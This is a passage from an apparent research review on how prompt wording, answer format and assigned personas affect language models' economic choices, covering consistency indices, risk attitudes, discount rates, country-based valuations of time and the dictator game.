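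GPT-4o mini is the clearest counterexample. With four cards, it opened the worst-case card in 95% of runs and the benefits card in 86%, so it saw both descriptions in at least 80% of runs. It still chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 34% of the time under loss wording, a gap of 66 points, compared with 60 when it saw no cards. The wording of the question seems to have affected its choices more than the information on the two cards, which the question had left out.

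## Answer format, dialogue form and reasoning before the answer

A prompt also sets the form of the reply. It can call for a letter, a number or structured data, contain one question or twenty-five, and require an answer immediately or after some reasoning. None of this changes what the options are worth, so a model with a settled preference should choose the same way throughout. Many tests of reply format use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to score how consistent a model's choices are.

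### Measuring consistency with two budgets

Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend each day on meat and tomatoes. On Monday, meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, and the shopper buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 35 units of meat and 30 of tomatoes.

At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket costs 35 + 60 = 95 points, so the shopper could have bought it on Monday with 5 points to spare. Monday's purchase therefore reveals a preference for Monday's basket. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket costs 40 + 40 = 80 points, so Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite preference. No utility function fits both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several purchases.

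The CCEI grades the contradiction by shrinking every budget until it disappears. With only 94 points on Monday, the shopper could not have afforded Tuesday's basket, so Monday's purchase reveals nothing about it and the conflict is gone. Shrinking the budgets to just under 95% is enough, so the CCEI is 0.95. In general, it is the largest number *e* between 0 and 1 for which some utility function U satisfies

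$$U(x_i) \ge U(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \; p_i \cdot x \le e\,(p_i \cdot x_i)$$

where x_i is the basket bought in round i and p_i the prices in that round. A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function explains all the purchases if the shopper may waste up to 5% of each budget.

Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that a score of 1 rules out contradictions but doesn't show which preference lies behind the choices. A shopper who always spends half the points on each food and one who buys only tomatoes both score 1.

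### GPT-3.5 under three formats

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budgets like these to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, in runs of 25 rounds with random prices. There were four tasks, in which the model divided its budget between two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 runs of each task, the average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people doing the same tasks. Of simulated shoppers who chose at random, 99.9% contradicted themselves.

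The score fell when the researchers changed the form of the question. In one version they wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". In another they listed 11 baskets from the budget line and asked for the best one.

| Goods | Original prompt | Prices reworded | 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
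| Money for self or a stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent, but to a smaller degree. When the prices were reworded, GPT-3.5 largely stopped buying less of a good as it became relatively more expensive. A shopper who always does this has a rank correlation of −1 between relative price and relative quantity. With the original wording, GPT-3.5's correlation was between −1 and −0.95 for all four pairs of goods. With the new wording, it weakened to −0.05 for the risky assets and rose to 0.27 for money shared with a stranger.

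Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, choosing a 50–50 split when the price wording was unfamiliar and "all or nothing" when it saw a list. Neither habit alone explains the low scores, because a shopper who always splits the points evenly, or always puts everything on the same good, has a CCEI of 1. The model must have switched between habits without regard to price, or inverted some of the prices. Part of the drop with listed options may also be an artefact of the index, which is calculated as if every affordable basket were on offer. A perfectly consistent shopper can therefore score slightly below 1 when the list leaves out the best basket. This effect is probably small, because a later model scored 1.000 with a list.

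### Four models, three ways of asking

That later model was GPT-4o. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the risk and sharing tasks, along with DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B). All four are now old. In the basic version, each model answered the 25 rounds one at a time, with the earlier rounds still in view, and could name any split of the 100 points. Other versions replaced the free answer with 21 listed splits, five points apart, or put all 25 rounds into a single prompt. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

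| Model | Task | One round at a time, any split | One round at a time, 21 options | All 25 rounds in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Sharing | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Risk | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| | Sharing | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.756 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Risk | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.739 |
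| | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.889 |

The two large models stayed almost perfectly consistent in every format, but the two small ones became less consistent in both altered formats. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant change in 75% of tests for the single prompt. This percentage is a poor guide to how much the format matters, because it counts the tiny improvements of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the sharing task equally with Qwen's fall from 0.980 to 0.739.

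Wang and colleagues think that a single prompt may prevent the models from working through the rounds in sequence. A simpler possibility is that the models match some answers to the wrong prices. The single prompt lists 25 pairs of prices, whereas in the one-at-a-time version the relevant prices come immediately before the reply. A small model that makes this error would give inconsistent answers even if its attitude to risk hadn't changed.

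### Consistent in each format, different between them

A model can have a CCEI of 1 in two formats and still make different choices in them. For example, it might split its points evenly when it answers freely but put them all into the cheaper account when it chooses from a list. Both rules have a CCEI of 1. Suppose the model has 100 points, a dollar costs 1 point in account A and 2 points in account B, and each account is equally likely to be the one that pays out. The free answer would give the client $50 or $25, while the listed answer would be riskier, giving $100 or nothing.

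Pooling the two sets of answers would expose this only in part, because two different purchases that each use up the same 100-point budget count as indifference on the index, not contradiction. The only reliable check is to compare the choices directly.

Wang and colleagues did so with the same four models and five decisions from well-known games. The models divided money with another player who had no say, proposed a division that the other player could reject, named the lowest offer they would accept, and paid into a shared pot. They also chose how many of 100 boxes to open, knowing that one held a bomb that would wipe out their winnings if they opened it. Listing 21 options instead of allowing any number changed the average decision significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. The changes affected all four models, including the two whose CCEI had hardly moved.

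Some of those shifts probably come from the list itself. When GPT-4o answered freely, it said in all 100 runs that it would accept an offer as low as $1. The list ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, so GPT-4o had to choose a different amount. With no variation between runs, any change would pass a significance test. The 55% figure also includes both shifts of a few dollars and moves from sharing half to sharing nothing, though the small shifts matter less.

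The persona tests in the same study show even more clearly that a model's preferences can change while its consistency stays about the same. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as one of 14 characters, defined by gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. CCEI did not change significantly in any of the 112 tests on the budget tasks, but decisions in the games changed in 35.7% of 280 tests. Occupations changed these decisions more often (48.3% of tests) than the other characteristics did (26.3%), and the lowest acceptable offer changed far more often than the payment into the shared pot. The CCEI result may not hold generally, however, since Andrews cites another 2025 study, by Wen, in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with the axiom.

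### Answer formats in current models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested models that were current in autumn 2026. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure payment at which it switches from the gamble to the certain option. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a model that simply compares averages scores about 9.5 because the sure payments rise in whole tokens. A lower certainty equivalent means more caution.

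The researchers then varied the answer format (a letter, JSON or free text), whether the sure payment came first or second, and whether the model answered the eleven questions together or separately. For each change, the table gives the largest difference in certainty equivalent it produced, in tokens, and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Variation between runs | Letter, JSON or free text | Option order | Questions together or separate |
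|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four models barely respond to the form of the question, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent moves by nearly 15% of the gamble's average value when the questions are asked together instead of separately. Larger numbers here mean less stability, although the paper at one point describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four. The models used their default reasoning settings.

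The same researchers ran 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with built-in reasoning switched off. Differences between formats mostly shrank from one generation to the next, and the full-size models became less cautious. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. The older models came closer to comparing averages when they were given all eleven questions together and when the prompt told them to explain their thinking first.

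Putting all the questions in one long prompt made small models less consistent in Wang and colleagues' budget task but helped early OpenAI models here. A difference between the tasks could explain this. The eleven questions all concern the same gamble, so a model that sees them together can see that the sure payment rises past 10. The 25 budget rounds each have their own prices, so combining them adds work without giving the model useful information.

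Stability is also easiest to achieve on this gamble, because a model that works out that half of 20 is 10 will get the same answer in any format. Arithmetic alone can't settle Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions, because the right choice depends on how much risk the client wants to bear.

### JSON and replies that decline to choose

Software that calls a model often needs the answer in JSON so that it can be processed automatically. Wang and colleagues required JSON in the basic version of their budget task, and their two large models were consistent under it. The clearest evidence that JSON can do harm comes from tasks with correct answers. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while a smaller Claude Haiku model lost 36 points under JSON. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. The proposed explanation is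 that following the format uses some of the model's capacity, which has no effect on easy tasks but lowers scores considerably on tasks near the model's limit. The suggested remedy is to let the model reason in plain text and convert the result afterwards.

The answer format may matter little when a rule settles the answer. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models approve or deny applications, such as a mortgage for someone whose credit score of 672 is below the required 680. Adding a moving story of hardship had almost no effect on the decisions, even when the researchers removed a reply field requiring the models to list the details they were ignoring.

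Neither result carries over directly to a choice between two reasonable investments. If the model reaches its choice by calculation, answering in JSON could make the calculation less accurate. If a JSON template puts the choice before the reason, the model has to choose before it writes any reasoning. Buchanan and Foster's one-token answers are the extreme case because they allow no written reasoning.

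The answer format also determines whether a model can say that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they would put first. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of these abstract comparisons. After dropping the undecided pairs, the researchers found that the values models endorsed more closely matched the values behind their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 (405B), the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The study did not test choices about money, but economic experiments that accept only A or B also leave models no way to express indifference. A model that favours the first of two near-equal portfolios might answer "no preference" if the prompt allowed it. Offering that option would test whether order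 effects express indifference.

### Explanations and payoff histories

In their lottery experiment, Ge and colleagues varied option order, gains versus losses, and whether the prompt asked for a letter only, a letter plus one sentence, or a letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. This gave a total of 324 questions per model.

The researchers compared each model's choices with those of someone who always takes the higher average payoff. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to that standard than asking for the letter alone, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from the standard, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning write more when asked for mathematics but don't calculate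 any better.

The order of the reply may matter too. The two instructions that ask for an explanation both mention the letter first, so a conversational model that follows that order chooses before it explains. Any difference in its choices must then come from the wording of the request, which changes the logits of A and B before the model writes anything. Ge and colleagues did not compare explaining first with choosing first. Reasoning models reason before they answer, which may be one reason the instruction had less effect on most of them.

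The other large change was in how the prompts described the lotteries. Some stated the odds, for example a 70% chance of $100. Others gave a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs, such as fifteen of $100 and five of $0. All the leading commercial models moved away from the higher-average standard when they saw histories. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal. Ge and colleagues fitted a number for how reliably each model picks the better of two gains, from 0 for a random choice to a cap of 1,000. For the last four models, it was between 27 and 221 with stated odds and 11 or less with histories. For the other three, which are reasoning models, it stayed at 147 or above.

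Training explains part of the contrast. When the prompt stated the odds, open-weight models trained for mathematical reasoning chose more like the calculating standard than sibling versions trained for conversation. When the prompt gave a history of outcomes instead, most of the open reasoning models also made sharply different choices, so their choices still depended on how they learned the odds.

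However, a history is only a sample, so it can misrepresent the odds. One of the three pairs sets a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96, worth $33.00 and $32.64 on average. Over 100 draws from each, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by about $6.50, some 18 times the true difference. A careful chooser who relies on the history will therefore often take the option that looks worse when the odds are known, so a change in choice between the two versions is not by itself a failure of description invariance. Differences between models are better evidence, because all the models faced the same histories.

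### Asking for a price instead of a choice

Procedure invariance requires that choosing and pricing reveal the same preference. The casino gamblers violated it when they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Noise can produce the same pattern even when a person's preference doesn't change. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), a study of people, gives the example of $14 for certain against an even chance of $30. Suppose a person values the gamble at $15, but the values they state scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of $3. In 37% of cases, they will state a value below $14 and so seem to prefer the sure sum.

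Averaging repeated answers removes that problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this in the closest test for language models, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Their prompts describe a user's tastes and ask the model to express them in dollars in two ways. One question asks for the most the user would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room. The other gives two offers with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

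The answers to the two questions should agree. Suppose the model says that the user would pay up to $300 for a room listed at $200 and up to $330 for one listed at $250. The first room is then $100 below the user's limit and the second is $80 below it, so when asked to compare the two offers, the model should say that the second must be $20 cheaper to match the first. Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons for each of six models, with 15 answers to every question.

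| Model | Two methods disagree | Each method favours a different offer | Misfit on hotels, as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2.1% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 88% | 10.4% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 42% | 2.1% | 45% |

The first two columns count only differences too large for sampling noise to explain. The last column shows the average gap between the hotel answers and the single set of dollar values for the rooms that fits them best. This gap was much smaller for flights and flats, between 1.6% and 6.1%.

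Qwen 3.6 seems the most consistent model in the first column but the least consistent in the last. This is probably because its answers vary more from run to run, which makes it harder to show that any given disagreement is significant. Counting significant disagreements therefore makes a noisy model look more consistent, just as counting significant changes exaggerated GPT-4o's tiny shifts in the budget task.

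Most disagreements change the size of a preference but not its direction. For Claude Opus 4.8, however, the preferred offer depended on the question in one comparison out of eight, so a booking service that values rooms one by one would sometimes reserve a different room from one that compares them in pairs. Pairwise comparisons can also be inconsistent with each other. Ford and colleagues compared offers both directly and through an intermediate offer, and the two steps did not add up to the direct comparison in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, although the preferred offer rarely changed.

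The test has three limits. It assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever the price of the room, which ignores tight budgets. It uses one wording for each question, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording rather than the method. It also compares only two ways of naming an amount, so it doesn't show whether a model that puts a higher price on one room would also pick that room from a list. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) has already used models' choices between hotel rooms to estimate how much they would pay for particular features. The larger models gave meaningful amounts, though for some features these differed systematically from human benchmarks. Asking the same models to state the amounts directly would show whether their choices and stated prices agree.

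## Assigned personas and attitudes to risk, patience and generosity

A prompt can describe the chooser as well as the options. It may open with "You are a cautious financial planner" or mention in passing that the customer is a 54-year-old secretary. Either line can change what a model chooses, although only the first is an instruction to choose in a particular way.

### When a persona should change the choice

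A model that is told to act as a cautious investor but chooses as before has ignored an instruction. When a model advises a client, an incidental job title in the prompt should change the recommended portfolio only if it is relevant to the client's finances or wishes. A researcher who uses the model to imitate the public, however, wants a job title such as "librarian" to affect the answers.

Consistency scores cannot tell a good persona effect from a bad one, since Wang and colleagues' characters changed many decisions without changing the CCEI much. Three other checks are more useful:

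- Does the effect grow with the strength of the persona? "Extremely cautious" should reduce risk-taking more than "somewhat cautious" does.
- Does it hold across tasks? People are not perfectly consistent here either, but a persona that makes a model cautious with shares should not make it bold with lotteries.
- Does it match the people described, in size as well as direction? If older investors are slightly more cautious than younger ones, a model that makes every older investor refuse all risk has the direction right and the people wrong.

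The third check is not enough for an incidental detail in an advice prompt, because even an accurate stereotype is a poor reason to give one customer different advice from another.

### Personality traits and stated attitudes to risk

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) varied the strength of a persona directly. It asked GPT-4o for the certainty equivalent of each of many gambles, and fitted the answers with a formula from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk:

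$$v(x) = x^{a} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -\lambda(-x)^{b} \ \text{ for losses}$$

If *a* is 1, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 for certain. If *a* is 0.8, it is worth about $42, so a lower *a* means more caution about gains. A lower *b* means more willingness to gamble to escape a loss, and λ measures how much more heavily losses count than gains. In the full model, the chooser can also distort probabilities.

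Without a persona, GPT-4o valued gambles at almost exactly their average payoff. The researchers then added a self-description before the task. It used adjectives for one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and words such as "very" and "extremely" to set the trait's strength. A persona low in conscientiousness, for example, was described as very messy, very irresponsible and very lazy.

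Openness had the clearest effect on attitudes to risk. As openness rose, so did *a* (a correlation of 0.63) and *b* (0.44), making GPT-4o more willing to take risks for gains and less willing to gamble to avoid losses, as studies of people also find. The effect of agreeableness matches findings about people less closely. Agreeableness had the strongest correlation of any trait with any parameter (−0.68 with λ), so more agreeable personas gave less extra weight to losses, whereas agreeable people generally take fewer risks.

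Personality prompts made GPT-4o more or less cautious about gains, but even those that used the word "extremely" never made it prefer a gamble to receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain.

The older GPT-4-Turbo went the other way, becoming more cautious about gains as its assigned openness increased. The adjectives in the prompts seem to be the reason. Low levels of openness use words such as "socially conservative", and high levels use their opposites. Within each set of words, a higher level of openness changed the choices in roughly the human direction, but the jump from one set to the other reversed the trend, so a test that used only the high levels would have missed this. GPT-4-Turbo apparently responded to the intensity words without placing the two sets of adjectives on a single scale.

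Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used personas that stated an attitude to risk outright. They wanted to pair agents with different appetites for risk, so they first tested eight personas on Llama 3.3 (70B), with 50 agents each. The agents played a foraging game with nine locations. Location 1 earns 1 point, location 2 earns 4, and so on up to 81, but the further an agent goes, the more likely it is to be attacked by a predator and lose 10 points. The agents had to learn the odds of attack over 120 rounds. From their choices the researchers estimated θ, which could range from 0 to 1.5. It is 1 for an agent that weighs points at face value, lower for a cautious agent and higher for a bold one.

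| What the persona believes and intends (shortened) | θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; takes the sure option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans toward the safer option | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best; weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| A fair risk is worth it if the reward clearly justifies it | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| *764 people playing the same game* | *0.74* |
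| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile; goes for the bold option | 1.46 |

The personas' θ values fall in a sensible order, and Okada and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between persona strength and θ. But most of that correlation comes from two jumps in θ. The firmly cautious and mildly cautious personas behaved identically, choosing location 1 and earning one point in every round. The mildly bold and firmly bold personas differ by only 0.07, near the top of the scale. Llama 3.3 responded to whether the persona was cautious or bold, but hardly at all to how strongly.

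The third row is the odd one. Someone who followed that text to the letter would have a θ of 1, yet the agents were among the more cautious, and Okada and colleagues use this persona as their "averse" type. That does no harm to their experiment, which only needed agents who differed. A developer who put the same sentence in a prompt to get a neutral agent would get a timid one, at least in this game. (Part of the timidity may come from how the agents learned the odds, which the estimate of θ has to disentangle from their attitude.)

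Okada and colleagues also compared ways of writing a persona. Naming the attitude, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", produced the same range of θ as their own sentences. Big Five descriptions produced values from 0.07 to 0.92 and also changed how the agents learned. So personality descriptions did not make a model seek risk in either study, while a plain statement of the attitude easily did in the one study that tested it.

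### Gender, age and wealth

Demographic personas don't state an attitude, so the model has to infer one. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models, Llama 3 (8B) and OLMo 2 (7B), 400 fictional personas, half men and half women, aged 20 to 60. For each persona, the models classified the person's attitude to risk, divided $10 between a fund of American shares and a Treasury note, and chose between gambles and sure sums, from which the researchers estimated the exponent *a*.

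| | Llama 3, men | Llama 3, women | OLMo 2, men | OLMo 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Put into shares, of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Exponent *a* in gambles | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The persona's influence shrinks with each row until it disappears. The effect of age shrank in the same way. Llama 3 put $6.51 into shares for people in their twenties and $4.31 for people in their fifties, but the exponents for the two groups were nearly equal. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models handle simple personalised decisions well but fail at complex ones.

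The first row is hard to accept as a success, though. Women are more cautious than men on average in the research that Liu and colleagues cite, but an average difference still allows for many cautious men and bold women, and these models portrayed very few women as bold. The fictional biographies may also explain some of the gap. Another model, Qwen 2.5 (72B), wrote them, including jobs and hobbies, and the sample biography describes a male cybersecurity engineer who follows the stock market and is interested in day trading. If such details appear more often in the men's biographies, gender alone does not explain the effect. Comparing pairs of biographies that differed only in gender would have isolated its effect.

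The result in the last row may have a simpler explanation than complexity. The prompt stated the average payoff of each gamble, and a model that chose by comparing that figure with the sure sum would not need the assigned biography. OLMo 2's exponents are all close to 1, which fits this rule. Llama 3's exponent of about 1.2 does not, because it means the model preferred more risk than the rule allows. As with option order and framing, the persona seems to have had the most influence where the model had no simple calculation to rely on.

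The version published in November 2025 (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds a Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers are suitably cautious for each persona. Any such score depends on someone's judgement of how cautious each persona should be. The earlier version proposes a training method that rewards the model for statements that agree with the persona's label from the classification task and penalises it for statements that disagree. A model trained this way learns to apply the classification more uniformly, including its labelling of nearly all women as risk-averse. The published version reports that training of this kind improved the parameters for losses.

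Wealth is a better reason than gender to make a different financial choice. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds as a rich, middle-income or poor person. One machine had a 50% chance of paying double, another had a 35% chance, and a third became more likely to pay after each loss. GPT-4.1 was not told the odds.

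| Persona | Starting balance | Stated goal (shortened) | Average rounds | Average bet, share of starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth, avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Middle-income | $500 | Steady growth, managed risk | 7.8 | 4.5% |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 | 13.5% |

The rich persona usually stopped at once without placing a bet, and at least half of the poor persona's sessions ran to the 50-round limit. Dubedy writes that GPT-4.1 reproduced the patterns of prospect theory without instructions to do so. But the prompt told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, and GPT-4.1 followed both instructions. Dubedy acknowledges that the prompts set different goals but argues, correctly, that they do not dictate details such as sessions 34 times as long. Still, this shows only that GPT-4.1 responded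 strongly to the instruction. Testing whether wealth matters would require combining every balance with every goal, to see whether a rich persona told to take calculated risks also plays for 37 rounds. The study also had no human players for comparison.

The game itself mattered little, which is more worrying because a model following a persona's goal should still detect that a machine is losing the persona money. On the 35% machine, each dollar staked returns 70 cents on average, yet GPT-4.1 rated that machine's fairness at 54 out of 100, against 60 for the fair one. For the poor persona, its risk rating had almost no correlation with the number of rounds played (0.03).

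### Discount rates and the drug-user persona

Testing whether a persona changes a model's patience also requires a numerical measure of patience. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and expresses the result as an annual interest rate. Someone with a continuously compounded rate of 20% values $100 today the same as $122 in a year or $272 in five years. That person should take $100 now over $120 in a year, but someone with a rate of 15%, who needs only $116, should wait. In one version, the prompt states the rate that the user wants the model to apply. The stated rate acts as a persona with a single trait, and it gives every question a correct answer.

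Psychologists often use a different formula, in which waiting costs most in the first days:

$$\text{value today} = \frac{\text{amount}}{1 + kD}$$

Here D is the delay in days and k is the discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated k with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They ran it on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the persona of a heroin user, and compared the answers with those of real heroin patients and a control group.

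| | k | $100 in 30 days is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B as heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B as heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| People, control group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

The heroin-user persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in both models, not far from the ratio of 1.9 between people who used heroin and people who did not. But in dollars, even with this persona, both models were far more patient than the people who did not use heroin. Reporting only the ratio would hide this difference.

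In a second method, the researchers raised the later payment, to as much as 20 times the immediate one, until the model switched to waiting, and calculated k from the switching point. The persona still made Qwen3-4B more impulsive, raising its median k from 0.018 to 0.033. But it made Qwen3-8B more patient, lowering its median k from 0.057 to 0.002, whereas on the questionnaire it had made that model less patient. The medians for Qwen3-8B are based on only 8 or 9 of the 27 questions, because it had no switching point on the others.

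The gap between the models widened when they reasoned in writing. Qwen3-4B as a heroin user switched its choice on only 3 questions and otherwise took the money now almost whatever the offer, preferring $20 today to $400 in a week. It was also impatient without the persona, when it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week and cited inflation in a similar choice. Qwen3-8B as a heroin user chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, and wrote that delay might help it stay focused on recovery. It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today.

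Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the larger model was drawing on texts about recovery, which praise self-control, rather than on how patients behave. This could easily happen with an addiction persona, since much writing about addiction says how people ought to act. Their evidence covers two models from one family, so it does not show that larger models generally err in this direction. It does show that a persona can fail the check across tasks within a single study, even when the model, the description and the kind of question stay the same.

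These shifts are even harder to interpret if the model has no orderly trade-off between money and delay to begin with. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested a wide grid of extra payments and waiting times. For most models, including several that reason before answering, the fitted choices did not show the expected pattern of waiting becoming more attractive as the payment for it grows. Inducing a sad mood did not reliably produce that pattern either.

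### The user's country and language

A persona can also consist of facts about the user that a system passes on automatically, such as their country. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared such details with direct instructions. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini chose later and larger payments under prompts that favoured the future, but they adapted only partially to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for.

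Other models adapt a great deal. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether to accept between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They changed only the user's country, covering all 193 UN members. The table gives the sum at which each model switched from refusing to accepting, averaged over three wordings of the prompt. The last two columns give the share of the variation between countries that each measure explains.

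| Model | Users in Africa | Users in Europe | Explained by average income | Explained by measured patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $20.7 | 26% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $6.6 | 82% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $6.3 | 84% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $8.8 | 39% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $18.5 | 24% | 7% |

All five models assign the highest price to Europeans' time. The prices from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 closely track income, which is consistent with an economist's view that an hour is worth what a person could earn in it. None of the models' prices track the patience scores that psychologists have measured in people from these countries.

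He and colleagues do not say whether the differences are fair, and the answer depends on how the model is used. If it is estimating what people in a country would accept, income is relevant. As an assistant deciding whether to take an offer from an airline or clinic, GLM-5.2 would accept about $1 for a user in Africa but hold out for about $6 for a user in Europe, even though the African user never asked it to settle for less. A higher threshold is not always better, because an assistant that insists on $20 will turn down offers that many users would have liked.

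For three of the models, the wording of the prompt affected the value placed on people's time as much as the country did, or more. Mistral Large 3's threshold was between $9 and $18, depending on the continent, under two wordings, and $25 in all 193 countries under the third. Claude Haiku 4.5's threshold was also $25 for most countries under that wording. Since $25 was the highest offer, the true thresholds may be higher. The averages in the table combine these very different results.

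Language is a less obvious cue than a named country. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which introduced the method that He and colleagues use, tested six models on offers of money for inconvenience, including waiting. Of the prompt changes it tried, switching from English to another language had by far the largest effect. The switch affected even Meta's Llama, which the other changes barely affected. The direction of the effects did not clearly fit the explanation that the models took the language as a clue to local prices.

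The language people speak could in principle be a clue to how patient they are. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), a study of people in the United States and Japan, reviews evidence that speakers of languages that mark the future strongly, as English does with "will", discount future rewards more than speakers of languages that don't, such as Japanese. A model that imitates Japanese speakers could therefore reasonably make more patient choices in Japanese. The argument is weaker for an assistant, because a bilingual user who asks the same question in both languages has the same savings each time.

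### Generosity in the dictator game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A purely selfish player gives nothing. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) cites a review of many experiments in which people gave away about 28% on average.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, gave the game to ten open-weight models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. In their version, the first player keeps the whole pot if the second player rejects the offer, so a rejection doesn't hurt the first player. Most models offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

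The researchers turned the offers into a measure of dislike for inequality, using a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the model gives away a share *p* of the pot, the result is worth

$$v(p) = (1-p) - G\,\max(1-2p,\,0) - E\,\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

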